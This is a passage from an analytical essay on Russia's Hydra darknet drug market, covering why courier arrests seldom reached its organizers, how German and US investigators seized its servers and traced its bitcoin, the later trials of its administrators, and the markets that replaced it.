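Police did catch people above the couriers. The Interior Ministry regularly announces wholesale-sized drug seizures and laboratory raids. Daly and Shortis also describe growing pressure from the FSB, Russia's security service, in Moscow and St Petersburg. They cite a January 2020 report in the Russian outlet Lenta.ru that FSB officers had detained dealers who worked on Hydra. One journalist told them that the authorities concentrate on couriers, laboratory workers and carriers who move drugs between regions, and that raids sometimes close a particular shop.

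Arrests of carriers should be the most useful of these, because police can take over their deliveries. But Daly and Shortis give no examples or counts, so it is hard to tell how often Russian police have done this.

In the largest case whose beginning is known, investigators in Leningrad Oblast, the region around St Petersburg, were looking for stolen cars when they came across a network that made alpha-PVP. In March 2023 a court jailed the organizers of its laboratory for terms from 17 years to life. The laboratory had produced three tons, enough for three million one-gram packages. That is about seven times the number of packages, of all drugs combined, that Goonetilleke and colleagues counted on Hydra in April 2020. Somebody must have hidden much of the alpha-PVP around Russia, and police were arresting couriers all that time, but they found the laboratory by accident.

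The Supreme Court's review describes another laboratory, in the bathhouse of a man named only as Sh. Officers who searched it found flasks, scales, chemicals and two canisters containing about three kilograms of mephedrone in total. The judges' account starts with the search and does not explain why the officers chose that bathhouse.

Owners seem to have been much safer from arrest than couriers. The owner of the forty-courier shop estimated that police break up five or six of the thousands of online shops each year, "but the owners are almost never arrested". He said his own shop had no problems with the law, although he supposed that police had caught some of the couriers who vanished. The owner of the shop with 300 employees told Daly and Shortis that three of his couriers and a chemist were under arrest, but mentioned no arrests among his 15 managers.

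Both men were talking in 2024 about the markets that came after Hydra, and both were still free to give interviews. An owner whom police had arrested would have given a different account. The estimate of five or six shops may come from trade gossip, though shop owners have some basis for it, since another owner said that shops warn each other about police threats. At the same rate, about one in 800 of Hydra's 4,500 shops would have been lost each year.

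The couriers' risk can only be guessed, but even a cautious guess puts it far above the shops'. If only half of the 8,000 people convicted of selling online in 2021 worked for Hydra's shops, and those shops had 80,000 couriers and online staff (near the top of what "tens of thousands" can mean), the person in any one job would have had a 5% chance a year of being convicted. That is about forty times a shop's chance of being broken up.

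Police did catch some people at the top. In December 2024 a court sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev to life in prison. Realnoe Vremya's *Drug-related deaths are decreasing in Tatarstan* (2024) describes him as the organizer of a network of drug shops. Russian police arrested Dmitry Pavlov over Hydra's servers a week after US prosecutors charged him. The sentence and the arrest both came after Hydra had closed. While it was open, no courier's arrest is known to have led to the people who ran it.

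### What a courier could not tell the police

One explanation for why senior figures escaped is that couriers had no useful information to give. The essay that Schneier quoted accepts this without reservation. Daly and Shortis are more cautious, writing that senior figures have escaped "perhaps" because of the system's anonymity. Salon has the fullest account of how this would work, but its writer also did research for Daly and Shortis, so the two should not count as independent sources.

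According to Salon, Russian police in the 1990s and 2000s routinely caught a user or small seller and pressured them until they gave up their friends, who then gave up the supplier. Buyers never knew whether the friend who sold to them was working for the police. This method depended on people having met, and with dead drops, neither buyers nor couriers had to meet anyone they could later betray.

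The court record fits this. L. and K. knew what to collect and where to take it, but the person instructing them was still unidentified when the case reached the Supreme Court. The forty-courier shop fits too, since it could lose one courier after another while its owner went undisturbed.

But police had other ways to move up from an arrest besides the old routine. Couriers could still lead police to the places where they collected bulk packages, and their phones held the shop's instructions. Russian investigators read phones closely when they wanted to. In another mephedrone case in the Supreme Court's review, the judges relied on the contents of a producer's phone to show that he had gone back to his waste liquid to extract more of the drug.

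Police could also have approached a shop from outside, however little its couriers knew. Hydra's shops hired strangers through public advertisements, so an undercover officer could have applied for work, including as an operator. Officers could have bought drugs or opened a shop. A lawyer told Daly and Shortis that American and Dutch police infiltrate drug markets in this way, and asked "what kind of fight is even going on in Russia?" An academic they interviewed thought the authorities were not investing in the undercover operations needed to take down online shops.

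So the couriers' ignorance explains well why the old routine stopped working. It does not explain why police did so little to replace it.

### What the police did not ask

The other explanation is that police had leads and did not follow them. Many of the people Daly and Shortis interviewed, including lawyers, journalists, researchers and a shop owner, believe some version of this. Their reasons are quite different, and some fit Hydra's seven years of operation better than others.

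Quotas are the most common reason police arrest couriers rather than shop owners. Officers have arrest targets, and a courier with ten packages counts as much toward a target as a shop owner does, for much less work. Daly and Shortis report growing evidence that such targets also push officials to manipulate the recorded amounts of drugs so that a case crosses the threshold for a longer sentence. They cite a study by Knorre of the heroin weights that police recorded and one by Ekaterina Travova of performance evaluation as an incentive to cheat. The threshold for heroin is 2.5 grams, so adding a tiny amount to a seizure just below it could add years to a prison sentence.

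In TalkingDrugs' *Cyber-Narcos*, a convicted cannabis dealer describes meeting men from Ukraine in prison in 2014 and 2015 who all had the same story. Recruiters had brought them to Russia and sent them to the location of a wholesale package, and police had arrested them when they went to collect it. He believed officers filled their quotas this way, and he later decided that the drug syndicate KhimProm was behind the recruitment. If he was right, some employers were deliberately giving couriers to the police. However, this is one prisoner's inference from other prisoners' stories, and most of it concerns the time before Hydra opened.

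Quotas alone cannot explain why police stopped pursuing suppliers, because police also had quotas before dead drops. Salon describes the pressure on users to name their friends as a way of meeting targets. At that time the easiest next arrest was usually the detainee's supplier, so quotas pushed officers up the supply chain, at least for a step or two. After dead drops arrived, the easiest next arrest was another courier in the same park. Anonymity made each step up harder, and quotas gave officers no extra credit for taking it, so the two explanations probably depend on each other. Without targets, officers might have followed the bulk package. Even with targets, they might have kept moving up the chain if couriers had still known their suppliers.

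Bribery is easier to document in individual cases. Many interviewees said that shops pay police to drop a courier's case or look the other way, and the former Moscow operator said his own shop had done so. In June 2024 the authorities arrested a senior anti-drug detective on charges of taking bribes from a local dealer. Daly and Shortis mention numerous cases of police or state officials running online drug shops, and cite a deputy head of Russia's customs academy whom police detained in 2022 on suspicion of drawing his own cadets into drug dealing. TalkingDrugs also repeats reports that high-ranking officials protect KhimProm.

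Bribes can explain why a particular case stopped, but they are a weaker explanation for why no case got through in seven years, since nobody has shown that Hydra's administrators or most of its 4,500 shops were paying bribes. A bribe is also evidence against the claim that an arrest left no trace to follow, because a shop that buys a courier's freedom has to get an offer and money to the police. The officers who took the money in Moscow had some connection to the courier's employer and used it to get paid.

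A journalist told Daly and Shortis that the Russian authorities, unlike the American ones, lack the skill to deal with networks like Tor. The Russian government promised in 2016 to break Tor's anonymity but never did, and a retired police officer admitted that year that his colleagues had thought the darknet was for a few technically advanced people. But the police closed RAMP in 2017, according to Goonetilleke and colleagues, and officers don't need to understand Tor to follow a bulk package. They also weren't making full use of the skills that the ministry had. One lawyer knew an investigator in its cybercrime unit whom nobody had ever asked to help with a darknet drug case.

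Interviewees often mentioned the state's other priorities, above all the war. One shop owner thought Putin was more interested in war than in his country. A journalist said the security forces had turned to Ukraine and terrorism, and that drug policing had suffered earlier, when the government disbanded its dedicated anti-drug body and gave the work to the Interior Ministry. The war may explain a good deal about the markets that followed Hydra, but it explains almost nothing about Hydra itself, which had been open for nearly seven years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion and closed about six weeks later.

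The same journalist thought the markets' servers were abroad and their key staff probably were too. If so, even a diligent investigation would eventually have needed help from foreign police, and Russia was badly placed to get it.

None of these reasons alone covers the whole period. The evidence for the general claim is still fairly good, because it comes from people on opposite sides of the trade and includes steps that police demonstrably did not take. But nearly all of it is testimony. No public file shows an officer recording a lead from a courier's phone and then deciding not to pursue it.

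### An illustration: how many arrests it takes to reach the top

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance that an arrest leads to someone above the courier. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that an arrest leads police one step up with probability $p$, and that $k$ steps separate a courier from the administrators. For Hydra, $k$ might be 3: from courier to shop operator, from operator to owner, and from owner to the administrators. All the steps have to succeed, so a single arrest reaches the top with probability $p^k$ and fails with probability $1 - p^k$. If police make $N$ arrests and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, all of them fail with probability $(1 - p^k)^N$. The chance that at least one gets to the top is therefore

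$$1 - (1 - p^k)^N$$

Let $N$ be 10,000, which is a little more than a year of convictions for online selling at the rate estimated for 2021.

| Chance of each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 98% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 71% | 6% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If reaching the administrators takes three steps, police are likely to get there when one arrest in twenty leads upward, and very unlikely to when one in a hundred does. The two rates would feel much the same to an officer, because nearly every lead would fail at either. Adding one more layer of staff protects the people at the top more than a large cut in the number of arrests. At one in twenty, going from three steps to four lowers the chance of reaching them from 71% to 6%, while halving the arrests lowers it only to 46%.

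The formula can rule out some success rates, because no courier's arrest is known to have led to Hydra's administrators. If each step had worked one time in ten, the chance of 10,000 arrests all failing would be less than one in 20,000. For that chance to be at least 5%, each step must have worked no more than about one time in fifteen. The record is not much help in judging rates below that, since at one in twenty, all 10,000 arrests would fail 29% of the time.

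The formula cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because $p$ combines them. To move up one step, police need to get a usable lead and follow it successfully. If half of all arrests produce a lead and police succeed with one lead in fifty, $p$ is 1%. It is also 1% if one arrest in fifty produces a lead and police succeed with half of those leads. Ten thousand arrests would look the same in both cases, but better policing would have different effects. If leads are plentiful, police who began to succeed with half of them would raise $p$ to 25% and would be practically certain to reach the top. If leads are scarce, even police who succeeded with every one would raise $p$ only to 2%, and their chance of reaching the top to 8%. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which police really did try to follow the leads, as some European forces have with hired saboteurs.

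The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Couriers from one shop lead to the same operator and owner, so the hundredth arrest there adds little to the first ten. If all 10,000 arrests came from 100 shops, each arrest had a 5% chance of exposing the operator, and each of the two steps above the operator succeeded or failed only once per shop, the chance of reaching the administrators would fall from 71% to about 22%. A policy can link the arrests even more closely, because if officers across the country have the same reason for stopping at the courier, none of the 10,000 arrests will lead any further.

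The steps may also differ in difficulty, in which case $p^k$ becomes the product of the separate probabilities, and the smallest one matters most. If police had a 20% chance of getting from courier to operator, a 20% chance of getting from operator to owner, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting from owner to administrators, 10,000 arrests would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching the administrators. If no owner could lead police to the administrators, no number of arrests would reach them. Hydra may have been close to this, because the shops rented space from people they knew only by pseudonym. The German police who seized its servers in 2022 did not have to go through these steps, because they investigated the servers themselves.

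## How investigators reached Hydra's servers and accused organizers

The investigation that closed Hydra began after US officials monitoring the darknet passed on signs that some of the site's infrastructure might be in Germany, Sebastian Zwiebel, spokesman for the Frankfurt prosecutors' cybercrime office, told the BBC for *Hydra: How German police dismantled Russian darknet site* (2022). His office and the BKA started work in July or August 2021. The BKA gave the date as August and said several American agencies took part.

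A site on Tor still runs on physical servers, and German investigators needed many months to find the company renting out Hydra's. Zwiebel described it as a "bullet-proof" host, meaning a firm that does not check what its customers run and avoids police requests for information about them. His investigators took their evidence to a judge, who allowed them to serve the company with a takedown notice. The company complied because police could otherwise have arrested its staff.

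On 5 April 2022 police took the servers, put a notice on the site and seized 543 bitcoin, worth about €23 million. That was about a week of Hydra's turnover at the 2020 rate, and some of it probably belonged to buyers and shops whose money was in escrow. Behr, in *Police Cut Down Hydra, World's Largest Dark Web Market*, reported that there might be other servers in other countries but that police believed they had found the main hub. The site went down, so they were evidently right. Every listing, chat, dispute and escrow payment had gone through those machines, so seizing them stopped some 4,500 shops at once. Before that, Russian courts had been convicting thousands of online sellers a year, but the shops had kept hiring.

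Nobody announced an arrest that day. The German case was against unknown suspects, and Zwiebel told the BBC that finding them was "the next step".

Zwiebel and the BKA did not mention arrested couriers in their account. Neither explained how investigators got from a Tor address to a hosting company, presumably because they want to use the method again. In principle, that step could have relied on a courier's evidence, but couriers dealt only with a shop and could hardly have helped with it.

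### Invoices for a data centre

The fullest public record of how investigators got close to Hydra's servers and organizers is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov* (2022), an indictment filed in San Francisco on the day authorities seized Hydra's servers. Prosecutors charged Pavlov, a 30-year-old living in Russia, with conspiring to distribute drugs and launder money. They alleged that from November 2015 his company, Promservice, leased and administered dozens of servers for Hydra.

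Much of the evidence is office paperwork. A data-centre operator emailed Pavlov's company invoices for €10,038.53 in March 2021 and €9,814.67 in July. Pavlov logged on to the email account at least 500 times between October 2020 and June 2021, about twice a day. He also received repeated cryptocurrency payments from Hydra's wallets.

Russian prosecutors later put the cost of renting and maintaining the servers at 1.5 to 2 million rubles a month, at most about 0.02% of Hydra's monthly turnover in 2020. The administrators could have paid far more, but a data centre still bills a customer with a company name and an email address.

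American investigators appear to have been well ahead of the Germans. In September 2020, about eleven months before the German case opened, an undercover agent ordered methamphetamine from a Hydra seller. The last log-in that prosecutors listed was on 14 June 2021 and the last invoice on 4 July, shortly before Zwiebel's office started work. A tip based on Pavlov's email account would fit that timing. However, the prosecutors did not say when they obtained the emails, which may have been after the Germans found the servers.

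The seller posted the undercover order from Ukraine to a post office box in San Francisco, so it did not involve a courier either. It arrived seven weeks later with 4.786 grams in it. The purchase gave the prosecutors the drug sale they needed inside their own court district, but it could hardly have led anyone to a data centre in Germany.

Pavlov denied the charges. He told the BBC's Russian service that his company ran no websites, acted only as a middleman renting out machines, and had all the necessary licences. According to ForkLog, he also said he would not have supplied the equipment if he had known what was on it. This could be true, since hosting companies often rent machines in bulk and sublet them, and many don't know what their customers do. The invoices and log-ins show only that he ran a hosting business. The payments from Hydra's wallets are stronger evidence, though a host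 unaware of Hydra's business would also have been paid.

On 11 April, six days after the American charges, a Moscow court ordered him detained on charges of large-scale drug trafficking. The Moscow Times' *Russia Arrests Alleged Co-Founder of World's Largest Darknet Marketplace* (2022) noted that Russia was unlikely to extradite him because it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

In court he told a different story, testifying that he received "a salary and bonuses" in cryptocurrency for maintaining Hydra's servers, according to Izvestia reporting cited in Alper's *Russian Investigators 'Seized $8.2M Worth of Crypto from Hydra Darknet Server Chief'* (2025). Prosecutors put Pavlov's pay at about 15 million rubles a year, which comes to just under 100 million over the six and a half years from November 2015. The wallets that investigators seized held 649 million. Pavlov said he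 had kept the coins in the hope that their price would keep rising, which could account for the difference. He cooperated and received six years, according to Kommersant's *«Гидру» рубят по частям* (2026) ("Chopping Hydra up piece by piece"), though local press in Perm reported seven. A defendant who cooperates has reasons to agree with the prosecution, but his testimony fits the payments that the Americans had already traced.

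Prosecutors also said that Hydra's managers sent people to Pavlov with bags of cash for the rent. The managers could distance themselves from a courier much more easily than from the person who kept the servers running, because somebody had to pay him regularly for years, partly in cash.

The sources describe the German host differently. Russian prosecutors said the servers were at Hetzner, a large commercial hosting company, which does not fit well with Zwiebel's description of a "bullet-proof" firm. American prosecutors mentioned only a "commercial data center operator". Hetzner may have owned the machines, while a reseller between it and Hydra had the bullet-proof reputation. German police did not name the host in their announcement, and nothing in Alper's account suggests that Hetzner knew what the servers were for.

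### The administrators on trial

Russian courts have since convicted two more people of running the market itself. Boris Gubko, a freelance IT specialist from St Petersburg, maintained the servers and defended them against attacks by rivals, according to Kommersant's *«Гидре» отрубили последнюю голову* (2025) ("Hydra loses its last head"). He denied the charges and did not cooperate. A court in Yaroslavl sentenced him to 21 years in October 2025.

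Russian police detained Alexey Baykov in Moscow in the spring of 2024, two years after the seizure. On 17 November 2026 a court in Perm sentenced him to ten years, fined him 4.8 million rubles, and confiscated money and property worth more than 1 billion rubles. The court found that he and Alexey Kornienko had controlled Hydra's development, operation and finances, according to UA.News' *Hydra co-founder Baykov sentenced to 10 years in Russia* (2026), which relays Meduza's reporting. The two had earlier run LegalRC and WayAway, the forums that launched Hydra. Kornienko is still wanted.

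How investigators found him is not public. The trial was closed, and the judge told those present not to reveal the defendant's identity, although the Russian press had already named him. Unlike the couriers, though, the administrators had a shared past. American prosecutors wrote that Pavlov had managed domain services for LegalRC and WayAway since 2013. Russian investigators describe a criminal organization that dated back to 2012 and eventually had 15 departments, including finance, security and human resources. After ten years of building a business together, at least some of the administrators must have known one another, even if the staff below them were strangers to each other.

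Baykov pleaded guilty and made a pre-trial agreement with prosecutors, who had asked for 18 years. He got ten, three fewer than the courier whom police caught at age 18. Gubko, who maintained the machines and admitted nothing, got more than twice as long as Baykov, who was convicted of directing the whole market. Defendants get pre-trial agreements by giving investigators something they want, and a courier who knows only a screen name has very little to give. Compartmentalization therefore also deprived couriers of the usual way to shorten a sentence.

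Once investigators had identified Hydra's administrators, the packages that couriers hid helped convict them. The administrators had never hidden a package themselves, so prosecutors had to connect them to drugs that other people had sold. In Gubko's case, prosecutors used sales in six regions, from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Kamchatka on the Pacific. Baykov's conviction covers more than 500 episodes. Kommersant reported that he had never been to Perm but was tried there because the last sale in the file was in the city's Kirovsky district.

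### Stanislav Moiseyev

Stanislav Moiseyev, whose role is still disputed, received the most severe sentence connected with Hydra. In December 2024 the Moscow Regional Court sentenced him to life in prison and 15 others to between 8 and 23 years. Prosecutors said the group had made and sold drugs in Russia and Belarus from 2015 to October 2018, and that police had seized almost a metric ton.

The prosecutors did not publicly mention Hydra. The Moscow Times reported that the state-run agencies TASS and Interfax, citing unnamed law enforcement sources, called Moiseyev Hydra's founder. Yet ForkLog's *Founder of Hydra Store Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Russia*, which also cites Interfax, describes him as the founder of a shop on Hydra. Reports still disagreed two years later, on the day Baykov was sentenced. The state news agency Prime's *Суд в Перми назначил 10 лет колонии создателю даркнет-платформы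 "Гидра" Байкову* (2026) calls Moiseyev the organizer of "this" criminal organization, meaning Baykov's, while Life.ru's *Одного из создателей наркоплощадки Hydra приговорили к 10 годам колонии* (2026) calls him the organizer of "another" one connected with the platform.

The prosecutors' failure to mention Hydra is weak evidence either way. Meduza's *Сисадмина даркнет-маркета «Гидра» приговорили к 21 году лишения свободы* (2025) pointed out that the regional prosecutors' announcement of Gubko's sentence also left out the platform's name, and nobody doubts that he worked for Hydra.

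The operation police found looks much more like a shop than a market. The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* (2024) describes laboratories in the suspects' homes and drugs stored in vehicles with hidden compartments. Hydra's administrators needed neither, because they made their money from rent and commissions. The dates also fit poorly with the theory that the group's leader founded Hydra. If police detained the group in October 2018, when its activity ended, the supposed founder was in custody during the market's highest-earning years. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market* puts Hydra's revenue at under $10 million in 2016 and over $1.3 billion in 2020.

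Alper, however, relays a claim by prosecutors at Pavlov's trial that Moiseyev was among the people who gave Pavlov money for the servers, which would place him inside the core. Kommersant also calls him one of the organizers, and reported in 2025 that members of Hydra's organization made and sold drugs themselves. Most of these reports fit the view that Moiseyev was a large producer and seller who also had some part in the market's early years. That would also match the exclusive links to chemists that gave Hydra its advantage over RAMP. But the Perm court's finding that Baykov and Kornienko controlled the platform is better supported for now.

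The published accounts of the case start with the raids and do not explain what led police to the houses, so it is unclear whether an arrested courier helped. Prosecutors described several dozen members who knew each other only by username and communicated through messaging apps or sites on Tor. Police still caught at least 16 of them, including the man in charge, so usernames alone did not protect people who kept laboratories at home.

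Moiseyev denied his guilt during the investigation, but a jury convicted him. The verdict was open to appeal, but no appeal result from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published, and reports from November 2026 still give his sentence as life.

If the October 2018 date is when he was arrested, Russian police got past the couriers at least once while Hydra was open, breaking up a producer with a ton of drugs. Buyers probably just went to other shops.

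### Did Russian police ever close a market?

Goonetilleke and colleagues credit Russian police with closing RAMP in 2017, the only large darknet market that Russian police are supposed to have shut. The closure is the best evidence that they could have closed Hydra. In the American indictment, prosecutors wrote only that Hydra's founders wanted to compete with another Russian market "that was subsequently shut down", without mentioning who shut it down. RAMP was also under pressure from its feud with Hydra, which Daly and Shortis describe.

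These accounts can all be true, since police may have closed a market that Hydra's backers had already weakened. But there seems to be no public record of a RAMP operation that gives a date, a host, a court order and a sum of seized bitcoin, as there is for the German operation. The claim that police closed RAMP is therefore plausible but has little evidence behind it, and the same is true of the argument that Russian police had shown they could do this kind of work.

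Accounts of Hydra's own closure are similarly uncertain. The Insider's *Одного из создателей даркнет-ресурса для продажи наркотиков Hydra приговорили к 10 годам* gives a Russian version of events, partly in quotation marks but without a named speaker. In this version, Russian police opened a case on Hydra in 2016 and discovered in 2022 that its servers were in Germany. The Germans then seized the servers "unilaterally" and gave the jointly gathered material to the Americans.

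Zwiebel, by contrast, credited the initial hints to US officials. His office had been working on the case since the previous summer, so a Russian discovery in 2022 would have come too late to start it, although Russian police may still have sent the Germans something during the investigation. Cybersecurity experts told The Moscow Times in April 2022 that Russia had been investigating Hydra since it was founded, which agrees with the Russian version. Russian police therefore probably did have a file on Hydra for years. But if they suspected a particular person of being behind the servers, they did not detain him until the Americans had published his name.

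In March 2022, before the seizure, Russian authorities arrested Pavel Vrublevsky, founder of the payment company ChronoPay, and alleged that he had run fraudulent payment schemes and helped launder money for Hydra. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), it was equally likely that he was in trouble for documenting ties between Russia's security services and cybercriminals. The case is therefore poor evidence that Russian police were closing in on Hydra.

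### Following the bitcoin

A public ledger records the sending address, receiving address and amount of every bitcoin payment, but not the names of the people involved. Tracing a payment means identifying who used the addresses.

Investigators usually start from a cryptocurrency address whose owner they know. An undercover purchase can provide one, because the seller or the site has to give the buyer somewhere to send the money. They then look for other addresses with the same owner. If one payment draws on several addresses, the same person or company probably controls all of them. This rule can turn one known address into a large group, though it can fail when a service deliberately combines payments from strangers. Investigators then follow the money out of the group until it reaches an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange may have the customer's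 passport and bank details.

By the day of the seizure, the US Treasury had identified more than 100 cryptocurrency addresses belonging to Hydra. Its investigators found that about $8 million in ransom payments from hacked companies had passed through Hydra's accounts. They also cited blockchain researchers' estimate that 86% of the illicit bitcoin Russian exchanges received directly in 2019 came from Hydra.

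Hydra sold a service to hinder this kind of tracing, the Bitcoin Bank Mixer. A mixer takes in coins from many users and pays out other coins, so the ledger shows no direct link between a deposit and a withdrawal. The BKA said the mixer had made cryptocurrency investigations immensely harder. In November 2021 American agents sent it 0.015 bitcoin, worth a little over $900, and got the money back at a different address, minus a fee. Because they knew both ends of the transaction, they could show a court that the service worked as advertised. Some people also opened fake shops on Hydra to pass money through its wallets, because only sellers could freely withdraw bitcoin. These shops probably explain part of the gap between Hydra's 19,000 seller accounts and its 4,500 active shops.

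Mixing works better for a single payment than for a regular income. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each payment into a mixer could match any of 20 payouts of about the right size and time. One of the 20 went to the real recipient and the other 19 did not. Suppose also that a busy but unrelated address has a 5% chance of turning up among the candidates for any other payment. After $n$ payments to the same address, the expected number of unrelated addresses that match every time is

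$$19 \times 0.05^{\,n-1}$$

That is 19 after one payment, about 1 after two and about 0.05 after three, so by the third payment the real recipient is nearly alone on the list. Real candidates don't fit this calculation so neatly, and nobody has published how the Americans traced Pavlov's pay or whether it had gone through the mixer. But a worker who collects a salary for years is easier to find than a buyer who pays once. Jim Lee, the chief of the IRS's criminal investigators, said in the agency's announcement that their skill in tracing cryptocurrency had helped to take down the site and identify the person behind it.

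Investigators could still lose the trail at an exchange that did not question its customers or would not answer investigators. Garantex was founded in 2019, registered in Estonia and run mostly from Moscow. The Treasury traced more than $100 million of its transactions to criminals and darknet markets, including about $2.6 million from Hydra. Hydra received $5.2 billion, so either Garantex handled little of Hydra's money or the tracing missed most of what it handled. Estonia withdrew Garantex's licence in February 2022 after supervisors found links to criminal wallets, but the exchange kept serving customers.

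Bitzlato seems to have mattered more. *Russian court sentences kingpin of Hydra drug marketplace to life in prison*, a press report that Kowatek reposted, quotes the claim that the exchange laundered "a substantial portion" of the cryptocurrency Hydra received. Bitzlato processed about $4.58 billion in total, but the share that came from Hydra is unknown.

Investigators could not count on exchanges like these to name a customer when asked. Governments also went after the exchanges themselves. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex on the day of the Hydra seizure, and US authorities arrested Bitzlato's owner, Anatoly Legkodymov, in January 2023. In 2025 the US charged two men it accused of operating Garantex with conspiring to launder money, among other offences (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). These cases exposed the people who ran the exchanges, but nobody has shown that the cases led to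 Hydra's administrators.

Investigators have also recovered only part of the administrators' money. The 543 bitcoin were worth about $25 million at the time, Pavlov's wallets held about $8 million, and Baykov's confiscated assets come to about $13 million at the same exchange rate, for a total of roughly $46 million. At Pavlov's trial, an official from Russia's financial monitoring agency estimated that the platform took 2% to 5% of each transaction, which would be between $104 million and $260 million of the $5.2 billion that Hydra's wallets received. The known seizures therefore amount to between roughly a fifth and a little under half of the commissions, ignoring rents, advertising and later changes in the price of bitcoin. Another expert at the trial put the founders' net profit at $1.3 billion a year, which can hardly be right because it is about three quarters of the turnover that the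 official gave. In November 2026 Kommersant reported that Russian investigators were still trying to get into the wallets that held the rest of the money.

### Which parts of the core investigators reached

Where it is publicly known how investigators reached Hydra's core, they started with something the administrators had to get from outsiders, such as rented machines, paid maintenance or a way to exchange bitcoin. None of these routes went through a shop, so they did not depend on tracing the three steps from courier to operator to owner to administrator.

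| Part of the core | Route | Result | Known part played by couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Hints from US officials, a search for the host, a judge's order | Seized in April 2022 | None |
| Bitcoin held by the market | Seized in the same operation | 543 bitcoin | None |
| Server staff | For Pavlov, invoices, email log-ins and payments from Hydra's wallets; for Gubko, not public | Six or seven years for Pavlov, 21 for Gubko | For Gubko, shop sales formed part of the charges |
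| Alleged co-founders | Not public | Ten years for Baykov; Kornienko still wanted | For Baykov, shop sales formed part of the charges and decided which court tried him |
| Founders' personal wealth | Searches after Baykov's arrest, and his agreement with prosecutors | Over 1 billion rubles confiscated; other wallets still locked | None |
| Exchanges that handled the money | Tracing on the public ledger, Estonian supervision, US charges | Bitzlato's owner arrested; Garantex under sanctions and its alleged operators charged | None |
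| Moiseyev's group, which may have been only a shop | Raids; what led to them is not public | Life for Moiseyev, 8 to 23 years for 15 others | Unknown |

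## What happened to courier work after Hydra closed

When German police seized Hydra's servers in April 2022, the shops lost their listings, reviews and any bitcoin still in escrow, but they still had drugs, warehouses, suppliers and couriers who wanted to be paid. Nobody counts couriers, so the best evidence of what happened to their work is how much buyers kept spending and where shops kept hiring.

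### The months without Hydra

In 2022, drug users told The Moscow Times that they no longer knew what was in the powders they bought and that some sellers took payment and sent nothing. Hydra's escrow had protected buyers against such fraud. Humanitarian Action, a charity that works with drug users, said young people who had bought synthetic stimulants on Hydra did not trust the new markets and had moved to Telegram "en masse". These accounts come from a few users and charities, without laboratory tests to back up the complaints about quality.

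Telegram replaced part of what Hydra had done. A shop could advertise in a channel and let a chatbot take the orders, but nobody held the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer found the package. The courier's job hardly changed, because couriers had always received their instructions by chat. The forty-courier shop worked this way until it moved to Kraken.

The new markets grew fast. TRM Labs' *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* (2022) reported that twelve new Russian-language markets had taken about 24% more in five months than Hydra took in the first five months of 2022. The comparison flatters the newcomers, because Hydra was open for only 95 days of its five months. Taking five months as 152 days, the new markets' daily revenue as a share of Hydra's was

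$$1.24 \times \frac{95}{152} \approx 0.78$$

so trade on darknet markets had fallen by about a fifth. Some of the missing fifth had presumably gone to Telegram.

Monthly averages calculated from published totals cover a longer period. The 2021 and 2023 totals come from Daly and Shortis's report, and the others from TRM.

| Period | Markets counted | Average revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hydra | $142 million |
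| January to 5 April 2022 | Hydra | at least $128 million |
| Five months after the seizure | Twelve new markets | about $99 million |
| 2023 | All Russian-language markets | $125 million |
| 2024 | All Russian-language markets | $108 million |
| 2025 | All Russian-language markets | $133 million |

The last two rows come from TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), which estimates that Russian-language markets took in $1.6 billion in 2025, more than 90% of all darknet-market revenue. TRM sells tracing services to police forces, banks and cryptocurrency businesses, so it benefits when customers think the problem is large. It has also revised its estimates. A year earlier, it put revenue for all darknet markets at over $1.7 billion in 2024, with 97% going to Russian-language ones, according to Batycka's *Russian-language darknet markets still dominate*. The newer report implies about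 $1.4 billion for the same year. That revision is larger than the gap between Hydra's 2021 revenue and the 2025 total, so a rise or fall in any single year is weak evidence of a real change.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of courier work. The median gram of mephedrone on Hydra cost $21 in 2020, and Daly and Shortis found a Kraken seller charging $33 in 2024. If that seller was typical, the same revenue came from about a third fewer grams, and perhaps fewer courier trips. But a shop owner quoted them prices starting at $24 in the big cities, so the price rise may have been small.

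Convictions for selling drugs rose in 2023, which also suggests that courier work continued, although police must have arrested some of those convicted while Hydra was still open.

### Four markets instead of one

By the end of 2023, four markets had most of the trade. The shares are TRM's estimates of how much of the money going into darknet markets worldwide went to each one, as Daly and Shortis published them. The dollar figures are those shares multiplied by TRM's total of about $1.58 billion.

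| Market | Share in 2023 | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | 36% | $570 million |
| Kraken | 27% | $430 million |
| Blacksprut | 17% | $270 million |
| OMG!OMG! | 10% | $160 million |
| Solaris | 3% | $50 million |
| Other Russian-language markets | 2% | $30 million |
| All Western markets | 5% | $80 million |

Daly and Shortis counted more than 5,000 shops on Kraken and Mega alone, compared with Hydra's 4,500. Some businesses were probably counted twice. The former Moscow operator's shop, for instance, sold on both Mega and Blacksprut. A shop with accounts on two markets can lose one without closing. Hydra had made this kind of backup difficult by penalizing sellers who opened on a rival site.

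With no monopoly, the markets had to compete for customers, and they advertised in public. At the end of 2022 somebody projected a hologram of a sea monster advertising Kraken onto a Moscow business centre. A year later a bus covered in Kraken's logo blocked two lanes near the Foreign Ministry for an hour. The markets also attacked one another's sites, as Hydra and RAMP had done.

The trade now seems to be concentrating again. Digital Money Box's *Russia's 'Kraken' Darknet Market Crypto Sales Soar 68% as Global Trade Falls* cites an estimate by Chainalysis, another tracing firm, that Kraken took $737 million in 2024. The 68% growth implies about $440 million for 2023, close to the $430 million that TRM's shares imply. For 2025 the main source is Global Ledger, which also sells tracing services. Its *Top Russian Darknet Markets* traced more than $1.85 billion in bitcoin through five markets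 between January and September, and Whale Alert's *Global Ledger* (2025) puts Kraken's share at about $1.3 billion, or 70%.

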